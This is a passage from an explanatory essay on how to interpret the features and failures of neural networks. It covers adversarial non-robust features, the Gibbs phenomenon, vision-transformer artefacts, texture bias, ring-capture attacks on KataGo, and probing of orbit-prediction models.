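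W. V. Quine, another philosopher, replied that the habit came from evolution, which shaped human perception to respond to features that helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce. This gives people some practical reason to trust the features that seem natural to them and to start with those. It doesn't solve the logical problem, since animals that tracked grue would have done equally well so far. Quine expected mature sciences to gradually abandon this natural sense of similarity for whatever features their best theories needed.

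Evolution did not prepare people to notice the features that adversarial attacks exploit. Quine's reply therefore gives no reason to trust or reject these features. Buckner argues that Quine would probably have accepted them if they improved prediction and control. Scientists might then have to do without the feeling of understanding that many people expect from an explanation.

The comparison with grue is imperfect, because nobody can separate green from grue before *t*, while researchers can already make images on which a network's feature and the visible object disagree. With such images, they may find that a network that seems to have learned to recognise birds has learned what the online essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* calls a "squiggly alien set", which contains many obvious non-birds and leaves out many obvious birds. Among ordinary photographs, this set would contain almost exactly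 the ones that show birds.

Buckner also treats "non-robust" as though it meant "incomprehensible to humans". Ilyas and colleagues' definition doesn't mention people, so a feature that people can see could still meet it. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether a feature is fragile and whether people can see it.

### The Gibbs phenomenon

Buckner takes his most exact example from signal processing. A Fourier series builds a repeating signal by adding smooth waves of different frequencies. Consider a square wave with period *T* that alternates between −1 and 1 and jumps from −1 up to 1 at time 0. With ω = 2π/*T*, the sum of the first *M* waves in its series is

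*g*(*t*) = (4/π) [sin ω*t* + (1/3) sin 3ω*t* + … + (1/(2*M* − 1)) sin (2*M* − 1)ω*t*].

With more waves, the sum follows the square wave more closely almost everywhere, but just after the jump it rises above 1 before settling down.

| Number of waves | Time of the highest peak after the jump, as a share of the period | Height of the peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 1.273 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 1.200 |
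| 5 | 5% | 1.182 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 1.180 |
| 100 | 0.25% | 1.179 |

The peak moves towards the jump but hardly gets lower after the first few waves. Harvey Mudd College's *The Gibbs Phenomenon* derives the reason from the slope of the sum, which is

(2ω/π) sin(2*M*ω*t*) / sin(ω*t*).

After the jump, the slope first reaches zero when 2*M*ω*t* = π, so the peak is at *t* = *T*/(4*M*). Its height is the total rise up to that time. When *M* is large, the peak is so close to the jump that sin(ω*t*) is almost equal to ω*t*. Writing *y* for 2*M*ω*t* then gives a height of about

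(2/π) ∫₀^π (sin *y*)/*y* d*y* ≈ 1.179.

The number of waves has cancelled out. The overshoot of 0.179 is about 9% of the jump from −1 to 1, and Orloff's *Gibbs' Phenomenon* shows that the percentage is the same for a jump of any size.

The peak is a good guide to where the jump is, but it is 18% higher than the square wave. We can still work out the height, because the overshoot is about 9% of the jump. If an electrical signal peaks 1.8 volts above the level at which it then settles, the jump must have been about 20 volts. This works only because mathematicians know exactly how the overshoot arises, and nobody has a comparable formula for the features of a deep network.

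### Checkerboards in generated images

Many neural networks that generate images used to produce faint checkerboard artefacts, especially in areas of strong colour. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) traced these to the way the networks enlarge a small image.

The operation responsible, deconvolution, uses each point of the small image to fill in a square window of the larger one. In one dimension, if each window is three pixels wide and starts two pixels after the previous one, the windows cover pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and so on. Pixels 3 and 5 get contributions from two windows, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 get a contribution from only one. In two dimensions the numbers multiply, so some pixels get four times as many contributions as others. The overlap is uneven whenever the width of the window is not a multiple of the step between windows.

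Strong colours make the pattern more visible. A network can produce an average colour by adding a learned constant, but the further a colour is from that average, the more the deconvolution has to contribute.

A network could learn weights that compensate for the overlap, but networks rarely manage it completely. Odena and colleagues found the checkerboards even in generators with random weights, so training could not have been the original cause. Patterns appeared at two scales when they used deconvolution in the last two layers, and at one scale when they used it only in the last layer. The checkerboards disappeared when every layer instead enlarged the image by copying neighbouring pixels and then applied an ordinary filter. The same change worked for networks that redraw photographs in the style of a painting.

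This is strong evidence for the explanation, because it predicted which change would remove the pattern, and the pattern disappeared layer by layer. But the checkerboards were an easier problem than the one Buckner raises, because everyone could see that real photographs don't have them. People can't check a classifier's invisible features that way.

Odena and colleagues also suggested a link to adversarial examples. Training a classifier involves calculating how each pixel affects the loss, and this calculation uses deconvolution too. Uneven overlap can therefore arbitrarily give some pixels much more influence than their neighbours, which might make small changes to those pixels unusually effective at fooling the classifier. They did not test this idea. It can't fully explain adversarial examples, because attackers can also fool vision transformers, which usually divide an image into squares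 that don't overlap.

### Bright spots in vision transformers

Vision transformers have artefacts of their own. These networks divide an image into squares, called patches, and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. They also have a summary token, which collects information for the classification. Each token draws on the others to different degrees, through a process called attention. Researchers often map which patches the summary token draws on to see which parts of the image the network is using.

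Timothée Darcet and colleagues found that, in many large models, these maps had bright spots in places such as empty background. The tokens at the spots contained unusually large values. Darcet and colleagues suggested that the networks were reusing uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. When they trained models with a few extra empty tokens, called registers, the spots disappeared.

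*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the spots to particular neurons. In OpenCLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, the large values appeared in the sixth layer, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at the affected patches. When the researchers copied each of these neurons' highest activity to a patch of their choice and set its activity elsewhere to zero, the spots moved to that patch. They could also arrange the spots in the shape of a heart. Doing the same with randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

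Setting these neurons to zero everywhere reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%. When Jiang and colleagues instead moved the spots to an extra, untrained token outside the image, the maps became clean and accuracy stayed at 71.3%. The network evidently needed the large values, but they could be outside the image.

The spots are both predictive and misleading, much as Buckner described. Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens from DINOv2, a model that learns from images without labels. The classifiers identified the ImageNet class 84.5% of the time from a token in a spot, compared with 73.3% from a token at the centre of the image. Yet anyone who read the attention map literally would conclude that the network had found something important in the background. Some attacks fool a classifier by adding written words to a picture. Once the researchers could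 control the spots, they moved them onto the words, which hid the words from the network and improved robustness to these attacks by 43%.

The cause is only partly clear, because knowing which neurons create the spots doesn't explain why training produces those neurons. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found large-valued tokens in small models as well as large ones. Some bright spots in the attention maps did not coincide with large values, so the two may need separate explanations. The tokens' content also depends on the model's design. In DeiT3-M, a standard vision transformer, large-valued tokens identified the image's class 79.0% of the time and ordinary ones 69.2%. But in PVT-b2, which shrinks the image in stages, large-valued tokens did so 63.5% of the time and ordinary ones 69.3%. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that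 registers remove the spots but regard the spots' origin as an open question.

This work supports Buckner's advice to look for an artefact's origin before deciding what to do with it. But the work doesn't show that non-robust features are artefacts, since none of these studies linked the spots to the features that make adversarial examples transfer.

### Sorting the features

In the *Nature Machine Intelligence* version of his argument, Buckner proposes a taxonomy of learned features. It first separates features that predict reliably from those that don't, then divides the predictive ones by whether people can understand them, and finally divides the incomprehensible ones into artefacts and properties of the data. Held-out tests can identify the predictive features, and experiments with volunteers can help identify the ones people understand, but there is no standard test for telling artefacts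 from properties of the data.

Buckner starts with two constructions from Goh (2019), *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. Goh examined simple features, each a weighted sum of pixel values, that might separate trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. The features that depended on fine detail were less useful and less robust than the others, and he saw none that was useful but not robust. But he found two ways to build such features by combining simple ones.

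An ensemble adds up many weak, fragile features. Suppose that 100 features, each scaled to a variance of 1, have a correlation of 0.05 with the label and are otherwise independent. Their sum, scaled in the same way, has a correlation of about 0.45. An adversary who can move each feature by 0.1 can move the scaled sum by about 0.90, which reduces its average agreement with the label from 0.45 to −0.45. The sum is therefore useful but not robust, even though every feature in it is real evidence about the label.

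A containment mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. For example, it might add 0.6 times a robust feature whose correlation with the label is 0.8 to 0.8 times an unrelated, fragile feature. The mixture has a variance of 1 and a correlation with the label of 0.48. If an adversary can move the robust feature by 0.1 and the fragile one by 1.5, the mixture can move by 1.26, so its average agreement with the label can fall to −0.78. The mixture meets the same definition as the ensemble, but all its evidence about the label comes from the robust feature.

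Buckner would discard containments, which he compares to grue, as unwanted artefacts because a better feature is always available. He thinks a mature science might keep ensembles. This is reasonable as far as predictive information goes, but he describes ensembles as robust, while Goh built them as examples of non-robust features, so keeping them would mean accepting their fragility. Containments can't explain the permuted-label result, but a network might still have some. Goh regarded finding a definition that separates the two constructions as an open problem.

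Buckner also wants researchers to find out which designs, settings and environments produce each type of feature. Engstrom and colleagues accept that only some network designs may be able to learn the useful features behind adversarial examples. Research on superposition has since identified some candidate conditions. Stevinson and colleagues report that interference doesn't require a deliberately narrow layer. Weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small, can compress a network's signals into fewer dimensions and lead to the same kind of vulnerability. In toy models, Gorton and Lewis found about twice as much interference between features after ordinary training as after adversarial training. These are the kinds of connections Buckner asked for, but they concern how networks store features and don't by themselves show which features are artefacts and which are properties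 of the data.

### When several methods agree

Buckner's next proposal is triangulation, a practice from sociology, where researchers often have no fully reliable method and no correct answers to check against. They ask the same question in several ways and trust an answer more if they get it repeatedly. For neural networks, this would mean training many different kinds on the same data. A feature that appears in all of them would be less likely to be an artefact of one kind of network.

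Agreement between methods is weaker evidence against an artefact if the methods could share the same fault. For example, suppose a real pattern appears in 90% of networks and an artefact in 20%. If five independent networks all show the pattern, the odds that it is real rise by a factor of (0.9/0.2)⁵, or about 1,850. If the artefact would instead come from a design choice that all five share, so that either all of them show it or none do, the factor is only 0.9⁵/0.2, or about 3.

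The Gibbs phenomenon shows how complete such false agreement can be. Fourier sums of 10, 100 and 1,000 waves all peak at about 1.18, so someone who compared only these sums might mistake the peak for part of the signal. A different method, averaging the sums of one wave, two waves, three waves and so on, reveals the mistake because it gives a curve that never rises above 1.

Neural networks can agree for a similar reason. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, almost every attack on one network also worked on others that had learned similar arrangements of the classes. Their agreement reflected real correlations in the data, but the vulnerability also depended on a narrow layer they all had. Comparing them with wider networks, which resisted the attacks, helped to distinguish a property of the data from an artefact, whereas testing more networks of the same design would not have.

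Buckner recognises part of this problem. Until researchers know which settings produce which features, they won't know what to vary. A large change can also be hard to interpret. Li and colleagues' results for networks trained without labels, for instance, could mean that non-robust features are artefacts of training with labels, or just that these features weren't very useful for the other training tasks.

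### Changing the pattern and explaining with it

Buckner's preprint includes another test, which he does not list among the main strategies in the published article. He suggests asking whether changing a pattern would change anything else in the world, because scientists usually want to control what they study as well as predict it. Medicine that prevented his migraine aura would not change the forest, so the aura fails the test.

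Buckner's main scientific example is protein folding. Proteins are long chains of molecules that fold into particular shapes. The network AlphaFold beat the best conventional models on 40 of 43 test proteins the first time it entered a prediction contest. Buckner speculates that such networks rely on "interaction fingerprints", complicated patterns spread along the whole chain that resemble non-robust features. If a network could also identify which concentrations of helper molecules would produce a chosen fold, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprints are not just artefacts.

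Failing the test is less conclusive. Buckner warns that the test may be too strict as a requirement, because some sciences accept a pattern that holds up in many situations even if nobody can intervene on it. Photographs pose a more basic problem. Drawing a cat's ears on a picture of a dog does not change the dog, so ear shape would fail the test along with every faint texture.

A fairer version for photographs would change the animal and check whether the feature changes too. Researchers could, for instance, photograph cats and dogs in the same places with the same camera. If some fine detail no longer distinguished the cats from the dogs, it had probably come from the surroundings or the equipment.

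Even a feature that passes might never make sense to people. Buckner replies that intelligibility is only one quality of a good explanation, along with precision, factual accuracy, fit with established theory, and stability when background conditions change. Scientists could accept less intelligibility if they gained enough of the others. He doesn't say how to weigh these qualities, and non-robust features seem to lack stability, because a tiny change to the input can reverse what they predict.

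### Does "artefact" depend on the purpose?

People often use "artefact" for a pattern they did not want, so the same pattern can be an artefact for one person and not for another. Buckner gives the example of J. J. Abrams, who deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares. Buckner also imagines two uses for a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The Gibbs overshoot emphasises sudden changes, which might help a doctor who wants to know when the heart beats. But an engineer who used the height of the overshoot to set a pacemaker's voltage could make a serious mistake.

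The spots in vision transformers show the same ambiguity. They make attention maps harder for researchers to read, but the network depends on the large values behind them. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) suggests that a few other tokens can take over their role. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) argues that such tokens often reflect structured computation rather than mere artefacts, and uses them to help generate images.

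Defining an artefact as a product of the interaction between a method and its input avoids much of the ambiguity. The overshoot is then an artefact for both the doctor and the engineer, and only the decision to use it depends on their purposes. But this definition is too broad, because everything a network computes depends on both the network and the input, just as human colour vision depends on both the observer and the light. To be useful, the definition must cover only patterns that another method would remove while capturing the same signal at least as well. The checkerboards qualify, since a different way of enlarging images removed them without losing the picture. Nobody has yet found such a method for most non-robust features.

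### Patterns that only other observers can see

Some patterns are real even though people can't see them. Many birds have four types of colour-detecting cell, while most people have three. Plumage that looks dull to a person may therefore show striking contrasts to a bird, which may explain why a mating display works. Buckner uses this example to warn against dismissing a network's features just because people can't perceive them. Networks might do so well at Go or protein folding partly because they detect complex patterns that people miss.

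Scientists can check whether a bird is responding to a real signal in feathers by measuring the light the feathers reflect and seeing how other birds respond when they alter that light. The usual evidence for non-robust features is that another neural network can use them, which is weaker because the two networks may share a bias. The filter behind the grey-looking photographs comes closer to an independent instrument because it isolates fine detail by a fixed calculation, but it doesn't identify which part of that detail separates one class from another.

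## How can failures identify the feature or rule a network uses?

To identify the feature or rule behind a network's answers, researchers need a specific guess and a test that could prove the guess wrong. The work has five steps:

1. State at least two rules that would explain the network's answers to familiar inputs.
2. Build unfamiliar inputs for which those rules predict different answers.
3. Control for anything else that changed in building them.
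4. Look inside the network for the proposed cause.
5. Predict new failures and check whether they occur.

A network that fails to recognise a cow on a beach may rely on grass to identify cows, or beaches may simply confuse it. Testing it on a photograph of an empty meadow would help to decide, because the grass rule predicts the answer "cow" and confusion predicts no particular answer. If the researchers made the meadow by erasing a cow, smudges from the erasing might affect the answer, so they should also erase a fence from a picture that still contains a cow to see whether erasing alone changes the answer. They could also look for signals inside the network that respond to grass and check whether suppressing them removes the answer "cow". If these tests support the grass rule, it should also predict mistakes that nobody has looked for yet, such as calling a horse in a field a cow.

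### Texture or shape?

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether image classifiers recognise objects by shape or by texture. Ordinary photographs can't separate the two, because things shaped like cats also have fur. The researchers therefore combined the shape of one class with the texture of another using neural style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. One image had the shape of a boat and the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks, which build up an answer from small neighbouring regions of the image, tended to classify these images by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape. Many researchers concluded that these networks are biased towards texture.

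Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the experiment left several factors uncontrolled. The "texture" also carried colour and pieces of outline, and it took up more of the image than the shape did because it covered the background as well as the object. The volunteers answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

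Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much of its accuracy each network kept. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the outline of the whole object, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up its parts. They used 800 photographs in 16 classes. Twenty volunteers saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of written names.

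| Share of original accuracy kept | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Shuffling leaves the texture inside each square intact, so a network that relied on texture alone should have stayed accurate. The ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three quarters of its accuracy on the 6 × 6 grid. It lost much less on the 3 × 3 grid, so it doesn't depend heavily on the object's whole outline. In these 224-pixel-wide images, the squares were about 75 pixels wide in the 3 × 3 grid and 37 in the 6 × 6 grid. The network seems to need structures that fit into the larger squares but not the smaller ones. Burgert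 and colleagues call this local shape and conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias.

The same design kept far more accuracy after modern training, so its dependence on local shape is not fixed either. The subject of the images matters too. Smoothing the texture reduced accuracy much more in ResNet-50s that the researchers trained on aerial and satellite images.

The two experiments reached different conclusions partly because they measured different things. A conflict test shows which cue the network follows when the two disagree, and a suppression test shows whether it can still recognise objects when one cue is suppressed. Suppose texture adds 3 points to the score of its class and shape adds 2. In an ordinary photograph, the right class gets 5 points and the others get none. The right class still wins with 2 points without texture, or with 3 without shape. In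 a conflict image, the class matching the texture always wins by 3 to 2. This network would look completely biased towards texture in the conflict test, but would not need texture in the suppression test. Geirhos and colleagues' result can therefore correctly describe what networks do when cues conflict, even if networks can recognise most ordinary objects without much texture.

The suppression test is also imperfect because its treatments were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a smoothing filter with nearly the same settings as the test's left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. The stronger treatment may explain some of the larger drop in accuracy after shuffling. Shuffling also adds straight edges between the squares, and the researchers acknowledge that such side effects could influence a network. When they suppressed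 two cues at once in a further experiment, accuracy was highest with only shape remaining, lower with only texture and very low with only colour. This supports their conclusion, although the "shape only" images must still have contained some texture.

### Circular groups in Go

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying all the empty points next to it, called liberties. KataGo, an open-source program that learned mainly by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then explores how the game might continue.

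Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, even though KataGo was using enough search (4,096 steps per move) to outplay the best humans. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group of the attacker's stones, and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

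KataGo might misjudge any group with a trapped enemy group inside it, or the error might come from the surrounding stones forming a ring. David Wu, who created KataGo, edited many of the misjudged positions so that the surrounding stones no longer formed a ring but the inner group was still trapped. KataGo then judged them correctly, which suggests that the ring causes the error.

Wu also proposed that, because a convolutional layer passes information only between neighbouring points, the network might count liberties by passing running totals along a group. In a line of five stones with one liberty each, the middle stone would receive a total of two from each side and add its own, giving the correct answer of five. A ring of twelve such stones has no ends, so the totals would keep going around. After eleven steps, each stone would have received eleven from both directions and would count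 23 liberties instead of twelve, making the ring look much safer than it is.

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes another rule that can fail for rings. It concerns eyes, which are empty points enclosed by a group. A group with two real eyes is safe from capture. An eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it, but a ring can survive with two eyes that look false by this rule. A network that relied on the rule would underestimate such a ring's strength. The attack relies on the network overestimating the ring's strength, so it fits the double counting better.

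Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal signals for a position that contained a ring with those for a copy in which one changed stone broke the ring. The signals were fairly similar at layer 25, but a few channels (sets of signals that cover the board) differed sharply at layer 26. A version of KataGo retrained on ring positions differed from the original in the same channels and in a similar way. This helps to locate the problem, but it doesn't show what the channels calculate or whether they cause the misjudgement. One could test whether they cause it by copying their values from the broken ring to the intact one and seeing whether KataGo's estimate changes.

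Such a test matters because a network can calculate something and then not use it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines Leela Chess Zero, a chess program. In some puzzles, its network looks ahead and finds the right tactical move, but the final layers override it in favour of safer play. Someone who had found only the look-ahead would have wrongly predicted that the network would solve these puzzles. Adjusting the network's signals to counteract the bias towards safer play let the network solve most of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way.

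Wu's mechanism depends on convolutions, so testing a different kind of network can show whether the weakness does too. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points within a single layer. An attacker adapted to this program won 78% of games against it, again by capturing rings. The original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games when the program used less search. The weakness therefore doesn't require convolutions, though the transformer may have learned a different faulty way to judge a ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only against itself has an opponent with the same blind spots.

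From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a retrained version that used only 32 steps of search. After more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version using 4,096 steps. Tseng and colleagues later trained another attacker that won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 version using 65,536 steps. They also alternated between improving a defender and an attacker for nine rounds, and the last attacker still won 42% of games against the last defender using 65,536 steps.

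The successful attackers mostly still used rings, but the rings differed in size or in the stones inside them. People find all these variants about equally easy to handle. If KataGo had learned a general rule about rings, the variants should not have worked, so retraining probably taught it to judge particular kinds of ring. One attacker also found a weakness unrelated to rings, where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

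In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that nobody knows how to make such networks truly reliable on them. Attackers can still have high win rates because they steer the game towards the remaining errors, however rare.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet, proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. A network that predicts orbits well might have learned either kind of rule, or neither. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed a test for whether a network has learned Newton's rule in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*

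Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position from earlier ones in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force imply the same orbits, so this accuracy could not show which of them, if either, the network used.

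The researchers therefore gave the network a new task: to output the force on each planet. A network that already represented masses and distances in Newton's way should have needed few examples. They trained it on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and summarised its answers using symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five separate samples of solar systems.

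| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's forces |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² |

None of the five formulas contains both masses, and three leave out the distance. As a control, Vafa and colleagues applied the same method to a model that received the true masses, relative positions and velocities. The regression found Newton's law for every sample, so the method could find it.

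Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. The formulas themselves may not describe what the network computes, though. The second one always gives a value between 0.54 and 1, whatever the mass, while the true force falls to a quarter whenever the distance doubles. A formula like this may be only the software's best fit to answers that follow no simple law. The experiment is strong evidence that the network did not apply Newton's law, but it doesn't establish what the network did instead.

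A similar experiment with the board game Othello gave a more definite answer. Networks trained on records of games almost always chose legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one. When the researchers then trained several types of network on small made-up tasks, the networks tended to treat different boards more alike if they allowed the same moves. This suggests that the networks had learned to group boards by their legal moves, which was all they needed to do well in their original training.

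*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined the inside of the orbit network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The network started with an unrelated list of random numbers for each bin, so it had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues tried to read each bin's position from its list after training and got an R² of only about 0.86. In the positions they recovered, points on a circular orbit formed four blurred clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly can hardly calculate distances accurately, let alone forces.

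They then trained new networks on simpler orbits, using exact coordinates instead of bins, and varied how many past positions the networks were given. When a network was given only the last two, the researchers could read the force from its signals with an R² of about 0.999. When it was given 100, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, but the R² for the dimensions of the ellipse was 0.998. The networks given more past positions were closer to Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses than to Newton's description in terms of force, and they also predicted orbits more accurately.

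The result for two positions has a simple explanation. Over a short time step Δ*t*, a planet with acceleration *a* moves so that

*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*Δ*t*².

A network that sees only *x*(*t*) and *x*(*t* − Δ*t*) has to work out the planet's acceleration to predict its next position, and acceleration is proportional to force when the planet's mass is fixed. The task therefore almost guarantees that the network will have a signal resembling force. Liu and colleagues' experiments show that the form of the input and the length of the history affect what a network calculates. A network with a force-like signal might still fail Vafa and colleagues' test, in which the masses vary and the network has to use the force for a new purpose.

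### Comparing neurons on familiar and unfamiliar images

The Go and orbit researchers knew what they wanted to find inside the network. When researchers don't yet have a good hypothesis, a tool for comparing neurons can suggest one. *Deephys* (Sarkar, Groth and colleagues, 2023) describes software for this. For each neuron, the software shows the familiar images that activate the neuron most next to the unfamiliar images that do. It also calculates an activation ratio, the neuron's highest value on the unfamiliar images divided by its highest value on the familiar ones.

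Sarkar and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits in which every digit had its own colour, then swapped the colours between digits. One neuron, with an activation ratio of 71%, responded to the same shape before and after the swap. Two others, with ratios of 91% and 84%, responded to the same colours even though these now belonged to different digits. A high ratio shows that a neuron still responds to some feature of the new images, but that feature may be a shortcut.

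An ImageNet classifier labelled a sketch of brain coral "wool", and the neurons that the sketch activated most were ones that responded to wool in photographs. When the network labelled a sketch of a soccer ball "honeycomb", the most active neurons were ones that responded to honeycombs. These neurons plausibly explain the mistakes, but only in part, because they came from the layer just before the output, where an image that the network calls wool would be expected to activate wool neurons. To find out which lines in the coral sketch led to the label, one would have to erase or redraw some of them.

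Deephys also measures how much a neuron's ranking of classes changes between familiar and unfamiliar images. For each set of images, it ranks the classes by how strongly they activate the neuron on average. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rankings. The "spurious score" is 1 − |ρ|, which is 0 if the rankings are identical and close to 1 if they are unrelated. Because the score uses the absolute value of ρ, completely reversed rankings would also score 0, so it makes sense to look at the images too.

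Networks are about 10% less accurate on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10, an older collection of photographs in the same ten classes. Sarkar and colleagues found that the neurons responded to almost the same things in both collections, which suggests that the features had hardly changed. When they looked at the images that the network confused, they found many more mislabelled and difficult pictures in the newer set, so some of the extra failures evidently came from the test set itself.

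### Predicting failures from the inside

All these studies began with a failure and looked for its cause. Examining a network first and predicting how it will fail would be more useful. In 2025, *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry* reported a warning sign in how networks represent their training images. Each image corresponds to a point in a late layer, and the images of one class form a cloud. Networks whose clouds spread in fewer directions tended to do worse on new classes.

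In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained networks of several designs on CIFAR-10 with different settings, and all of them reached between 88% and 95% accuracy on ordinary test images. They then froze each network and trained only a new final layer to recognise classes from other datasets. Two measures of the clouds of activations that each class produces predicted success on the new classes much better than ordinary test accuracy did. Effective dimension counts the directions that matter for separating classes, and utility measures how efficiently the network compresses the variation within a class.

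Chou and colleagues next applied the measures to public ImageNet networks that came with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights were always more accurate on ImageNet. For 14 designs, both measures favoured the same set, and the researchers predicted that this set would do better on nine other datasets. Their predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy would have been right about a third of the time.

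That comparison overstates how well the method works. The measures favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 designs, and choosing the older weights every time would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. The method also did poorly on two large vision transformers, getting one of nine comparisons right for one and four of nine for the other.

The measures also did not work for some kinds of unfamiliar input. On corrupted versions of the training classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. D'Amour and colleagues had found it nearly useless for this, perhaps because their networks barely differed in test accuracy. Even when the cloud measures correctly predict that a network will struggle, they don't identify the feature responsible or the wrong answers the network will give.

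Li, Kaufmann and colleagues came closer to predicting a specific rule in small networks that classify strings of parentheses. Chou and colleagues note that Li, Kaufmann and colleagues used attention patterns on familiar text to predict behaviour on unfamiliar text. Networks whose attention followed the nesting of the parentheses were more likely to apply the nesting rule to strings such as ")(", and so to reject them. This was true even of networks that could apply the rule with those attention patterns disabled. A pattern inside a network can therefore help predict its answers without causing them.

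## Does a failure show that the network lacks the knowledge?

Leela Chess Zero's overridden moves show that a network can work out the right answer and still give a wrong one. Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, cognitive scientists distinguish a system's competence, which is what it knows or can compute, from its performance, which is what it shows under particular test conditions. A native English speaker may accidentally say "I swimmed yesterday", or get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses because working memory is limited. Neither mistake shows that the speaker doesn't know English grammar. But if the same person can't follow a conversation in Mandarin, they lack knowledge of the language.

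### Fair comparisons between people and machines

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers who compare people with machines usually neglect the distinction between performance and competence, although psychologists who study infants and animals rely on it. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore tested infants with puppet shows, which require no hand movements. The infants stared longer at objects that floated than at objects that rested on something, as if the floating surprised them.

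Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

Firestone recommends three ways to compare people and machines more fairly: give machines human limits, give people the machines' limits, or choose different test materials for each. Zhou and Firestone had done the second by making people choose from a network's list of labels. An example of the third uses small pieces cut from photographs. People recognise an object until the piece shrinks below a critical size, and then their accuracy collapses. Networks' accuracy on the same pieces declined gradually, which seemed to show that they recognise objects in a fundamentally different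 way. But researchers had chosen those pieces by testing people, and when another team chose pieces by testing networks, the networks' accuracy also collapsed abruptly.

One difference between people and networks remained after this kind of scrutiny. Nine convolutional networks learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but performed at or near chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million. The images were simple, and people and networks had the same two answers to choose from. Firestone therefore thought these networks really lacked the ability. His conclusion applies only to networks of that type, and he noted that a different design had managed the task by inefficient brute force.

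Apart from missing knowledge, an error can have at least five causes:

- The network misperceives the input, for example by miscounting the objects in a picture.
- It gives the right answer in a format that the scoring program rejects.
- It reaches a limit on the length of its output.
- The question has no correct answer.
- It knows the rule but makes a slip in applying it.

### Scoring the rule separately from the answer

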